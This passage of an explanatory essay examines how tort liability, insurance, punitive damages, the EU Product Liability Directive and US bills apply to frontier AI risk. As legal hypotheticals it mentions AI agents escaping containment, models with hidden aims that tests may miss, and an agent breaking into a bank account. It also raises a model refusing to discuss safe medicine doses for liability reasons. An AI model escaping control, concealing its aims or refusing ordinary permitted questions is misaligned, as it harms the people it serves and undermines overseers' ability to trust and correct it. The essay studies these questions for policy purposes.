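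Lawyers have responded to such rulings by advising companies to write less down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers handling data breaches often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or not to write a report at all. This left the companies' security staff with less to learn from. The study is some of the best evidence for Ramakrishnan's worry because it describes what companies did in a field close to AI. However, it concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, not decisions about whether to look for dangers beforehand.

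Attorney-client privilege does not protect published risk reports or executives' essays, and it usually protects staff messages only if they seek legal advice. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and on whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. That statement could help a plaintiff suing Anthropic more than his estimates of catastrophe would, because it would make it harder for the company to argue that more care would have made no difference.

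### What developers publish and withhold

Developers have published much that could hurt them in court. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters, and its risk reports list weaknesses in its own tests. Fear of liability evidently did not prevent these disclosures. Anthropic also has reasons to be more open than an ordinary company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares, describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects.

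In a share offering, fear of lawsuits from investors also encourages disclosure. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic's section mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lucas (2026) predicted in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity* that litigants would cite the phrase.

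A company can list many risks without being candid about them. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about risks to anyone other than investors. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

Outsiders have a harder time finding out what developers withhold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about automated research, but it may have been protecting trade secrets or security. Outsiders cannot tell whether its lawyers were also worried about lawsuits. They also cannot count the studies that a company decided not to start.

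Outside evaluators can make it harder for developers to stay ignorant of risks. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI wrote in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can publish independently, but that it can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

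A developer still knows about a finding that has been redacted from a public report. Once METR has told Anthropic about a faulty safeguard, a later claimant can argue that the company had notice, and can ask a court to order disclosure of the full report. A developer that wanted to avoid such evidence would have to keep evaluators out or limit what they examine. Ramakrishnan points out that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access, and that many used to work at those companies and may still own shares. They therefore have reasons to be tactful.

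A legal duty to test would stop developers from choosing not to look for risks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei's November essay called for embedded evaluators and for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Ramakrishnan also concludes that regulation before any harm occurs is urgently needed. He and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, have argued that regulation's main task for now may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, and so reduce disagreement about them. Ramakrishnan considers a milder alternative, making developers that lose a lawsuit pay extra damages if they had not hired independent investigators, but he doubts that this would be enough.

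### Does liability make other industries safer?

Findings from other industries are mixed. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after several American states capped damages for medical malpractice, which suggests that the threat of liability had made doctors more careful. But Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that some limits on liability, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, were associated with fewer accidental deaths, possibly because cheaper medicines and safety products reached more people.

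In the early 1990s, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied American manufacturers' liability costs and research spending. They found that higher liability costs were associated with more innovation up to a point, but very high costs were associated with less. This finding is more relevant to Ramakrishnan's concern, but a company can spend more on designing new products while avoiding research into the dangers of its old ones.

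Lawsuits also uncover information that companies would not have volunteered. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls, and a summary of several studies which found that reputational damage deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. If so, a developer has more to fear from a leaked memo than Shavell's calculation suggests. That could make it more careful about safety, or only about what it puts in writing.

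None of this research measures how often companies choose not to investigate a danger. The theory is sound, and the evidence from data breaches supports part of it, but nobody has shown that liability has reduced safety research at AI companies.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability has a second weakness, which would remain even if developers investigated every risk. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses between three safety regimes when a possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The table shows each regime's cost plus the expected loss, first for society and then for the developer if it is always liable. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer with $131 billion, the amount Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand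 when it filed to sell shares.

| Safety regime | Its cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | To a $5 billion developer | To a $131 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $2.62 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $1.32 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $705 million |
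| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $331 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. The larger developer has enough to lose that it would choose that regime, but the smaller developer would choose the basic one.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the smaller developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive regime, since taking more care improves its chance of escaping all liability. His figures only partly support this. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer could expect to lose if it took no precautions. The advanced regime would be worth buying if it reliably protected the developer from liability. But a jury that applied the Hand formula would find the regime inadequate, because spending another $150 million would prevent an expected loss of $800 million.

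The largest developers could now pay for a very large accident. Anthropic's share offering raised $81 billion in November, according to Ortutay, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. Not all of its money would be available to victims, because its suppliers would also want to be paid. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A catastrophe costing trillions would exceed its resources even without those commitments.

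Insurance normally helps to fill this gap. An insurer can pay victims when the company can't, and it can charge less to customers that take precautions. But Anthropic warned in its October filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The company also said that insurers might lack both the expertise and the capacity to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Expertise matters as much as capacity because an insurer must be able to estimate a risk before it can charge a developer less for reducing it.

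Insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that insurers are withdrawing from AI more generally and proposes policies to build up an insurance market.

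The calculations also assume that managers weigh a 1% chance of ruin as carefully as any other cost. Some critics of AI liability think managers instead tend to ignore very unlikely disasters, since nobody can estimate the odds well and the company would not survive anyway.

A company that expects to be ruined may become less careful. Suppose a developer's AI agent has caused enormous damage, and the victims' lawsuits will take three years. If the developer is likely to lose everything, it has little more to lose from a second accident, but a very profitable new model might save it. Ramakrishnan warns that such a company could decide to speed up development. The prospect of a jury hearing about its later behaviour might restrain it a little.

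## Would other liability rules make expert disagreement matter less?

A claimant in a negligence case gets nothing without persuading the jury that the danger was foreseeable. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm regardless of what it knew. Lawmakers could also keep negligence but make carelessness easier to infer, or decide in advance what developers must do. Under most of these changes, experts would still disagree in court, but about a different question.

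### Strict liability and near misses

Gabriel Weil wants liability to deter even disasters that would bankrupt a developer. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, his paper, argues that American tort law cannot do this now, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would start with strict liability, which applies without fault. In Noema, he compared developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which are already subject to strict liability. According to Harvard College (2026), where he gave a talk, he would also make developers carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities grow.

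Weil's most unusual proposal is to award punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents related to a catastrophic risk, because no court could collect full damages after a catastrophe. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that companies should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose an AI agent escapes and does $50 million of damage. There was a 10% chance of an accident like this, and a much smaller chance of an escape that would have cost $1 trillion. Since the smaller accident happens only one time in ten, the punitive award has to be ten times the expected loss from the catastrophe. (This ignores whatever the developer could have paid after the catastrophe.)

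| Estimated chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 billion |

The victims would receive their $50 million whichever estimate was right. But the size of the punitive award would now depend on which expert's estimate the court accepted, and a judge might well exclude all three because nobody has a reliable method for producing them. Weil hopes technical researchers will help develop one.

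Weil's plan also faces legal obstacles, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the middle award in the table is 200 times the compensation. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that his plan works poorly for dangers that are unlikely to give any warning, since there would be no smaller accident to sue over.

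Even ordinary strict liability still depends partly on foreseeability. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. A developer could call sceptical experts to persuade the judge that its work creates no such risk.

A legislature could avoid that argument by naming the activity in a statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when developers keep the evidence inside their laboratories. Claimants would still have to prove causation.

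### Misuse and lost benefits

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model helps to cause, although the developer collects only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for offering good lessons, which seems wrong. A developer would also have a reason to stop its model from discussing safe doses of a common medicine, since the developer would be liable whenever someone used the answer for self-harm.

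Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, recommends subsidies for AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to refuse to answer a particular question. A subsidy for particular useful answers might, but he thinks legislators are unlikely to enact one and that administering it would take a great deal of expertise.

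A narrower rule could cover only exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that attacks power stations on its own is plainly dangerous, but it is less clear whether the rule should cover one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code. He thinks judges would have to ask how much harm each ability was likely to cause and whether there was a good reason to release it, as they already do in negligence cases.

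These objections are strong against a rule that covers every misuse but weaker against one limited to agents that escape, because no customer benefits from an escape and the developer controls how the agents are contained.

### When a model does what would be a crime

Ramakrishnan's alternative builds on an old doctrine. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The passer-by won without showing what anyone had done wrong, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if people are careful.

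Ramakrishnan would apply similar reasoning to AI. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or plainly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the case could go to the jury without any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

This malfunction rule would help plaintiffs most where experts disagree about precautions. If an agent broke into a stranger's bank account, the stranger would not need an expert to name a missing safeguard, so her claim could survive even if the judge excluded her only expert on that question. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm from such behaviour, which negligence law often leaves uncompensated.

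The heart patient's family would benefit less, because a scheduler who misjudges an urgent case does not commit a crime. Ramakrishnan also distinguishes plain errors from plausible judgements that turn out to be wrong, so the family would probably need a doctor to testify that the agent's ranking was absurd.

The rule also depends on whether tests can reveal a model's hidden aims, which experts dispute. Ramakrishnan reasons that an obvious malfunction suggests the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. But there may be no reliable test for hidden aims. A developer could call experts to say so, and the jury could still find in its favour. The claimant's best answer would be that it was careless to release a powerful system that nobody knew how to test.

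### Judging by later knowledge

A court could instead judge a product by what scientists know at the time of trial, as New Jersey's Supreme Court in effect did in *Beshada*. Omri Ben-Shahar examined this approach in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998). The argument for it depends largely on whether the manufacturer could have discovered the danger sooner.

If an affordable test would reveal the danger, judging by hindsight encourages the manufacturer to run it, as strict liability does. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the scheduling agent has a flaw that would cause $100 million of injuries, and no test for it exists. The developer still won't make a $20 million repair, because the expected injuries come to only $10 million. Judging by hindsight then shifts the loss from patients to the developer without making the agent safer, although the developer might decide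 not to sell it. The rule also settles a dispute between experts only if the science has advanced enough by the time of trial. Experts on glyphosate still disagreed when the Roundup cases reached juries.

Luigi Franzoni's *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (2017) compares negligence with strict liability when people dislike risks of unknown probability, a dislike economists call ambiguity aversion. If a company has taken due care, negligence leaves such a risk with the potential victims, while strict liability puts it on the company. Franzoni finds strict liability preferable when the company is less averse to ambiguity than the victims and can estimate the probability more precisely. A frontier AI developer can probably make the more precise estimate, because it has the best access to its own model. It is less clear that the developer is less averse to ambiguity, since a company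 that one accident could ruin, and that insurers hesitate to cover, may be highly averse to it.

### Europe's defence of scientific ignorance

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, imposes liability without proof of carelessness but lets companies plead that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. (In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove.)

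The claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Judges must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, much as Ramakrishnan proposes. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

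Only individuals can claim under the directive, and mainly for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. The heart patient's family could claim, but a company such as Hugging Face could not.

The defence applies if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. The company must prove that this was so when it put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product. A developer that continues to update a model would therefore have to keep up with research.

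A similar defence has existed since the 1985 Product Liability Directive. In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the Commission complained that a British statute made the defence depend only on what a producer of similar goods might be expected to discover. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the directive. But it held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice.

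Advocate General Tesauro, whose opinion advised the Court but did not bind it, thought that the majority view among scientists was not decisive, and that once even one isolated scientist had identified a risk, a manufacturer could no longer call it unforeseeable, provided the research was accessible. He contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. His standard is much stricter than the one in *Johnson*, where the Californian court said a manufacturer could ignore a speculative risk supported by a single isolated report.

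An English judge, Mr Justice Burton, considered the defence in *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), after more than 100 patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. Burton held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. He also thought that whether the blood service could have avoided the infections was irrelevant to whether the blood was defective, but later English judges have disagreed with him on that point.

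Under Burton's reasoning, a developer could not base the defence on the lack of a reliable test for hidden aims, because researchers have already published work on the risk. It could not base the defence on the sceptics' doubts either if a court accepted Tesauro's view. Those doubts could still help the developer dispute whether its model was defective or had caused the injury.

Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. The new directive lets member states keep such exceptions. Any member state may also remove the defence for a particular category of product, such as AI agents, if this is proportionate and serves a public interest.

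### Fixing the standard in advance

American legislators have proposed settling some of these questions before anyone is hurt, for example through a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their products to serve clients, provided the developers publish specified information about their models. It would not excuse recklessness. If it covered the hospital's scheduling agent, the heart patient's family would lose an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, whatever the experts said about precautions. The bill has not passed.

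California's SB 813, also from 2025, originally offered developers a defence in injury lawsuits if a private body designated by the state had certified their model. It did not pass that year. Under such a law, the main dispute would move from the courtroom to the certifying body, so it would matter a great deal who was allowed to certify models.

Two current federal proposals differ on who would certify outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, also requires outside evaluators, but Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would let them certify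 themselves, unlike the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. In a negligence case, a jury could reasonably give weight to a licensed evaluator's approval but should give much less to approval from an evaluator the developer chose for its leniency.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a report would be strong evidence that the developer had notice. If the government tried to block a model and failed, the developer would surely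 cite the ruling to a later jury, although it would be weak evidence about smaller harms.

The draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Ordinary negligence claims for damages are not on that list, so they would probably survive. But Hashim notes that state courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and said it will revise it. After *Durnell*, a developer could use imprecise wording to argue that federal law blocks negligence claims too.

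Other proposals would make it easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create federal claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025). A claimant who could not prove negligence might still win on one of the last two. It has not become law.
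- Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). This would settle the question of duty but leave experts to argue about what was foreseeable. It was still only a draft when Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* judged it unlikely to advance as written.
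- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft of October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. It could help strangers harmed by an escaped agent.
- Senate negotiators from both parties want developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, so the effect on private lawsuits is unknown.

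The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any federal bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new bills on testing and liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).
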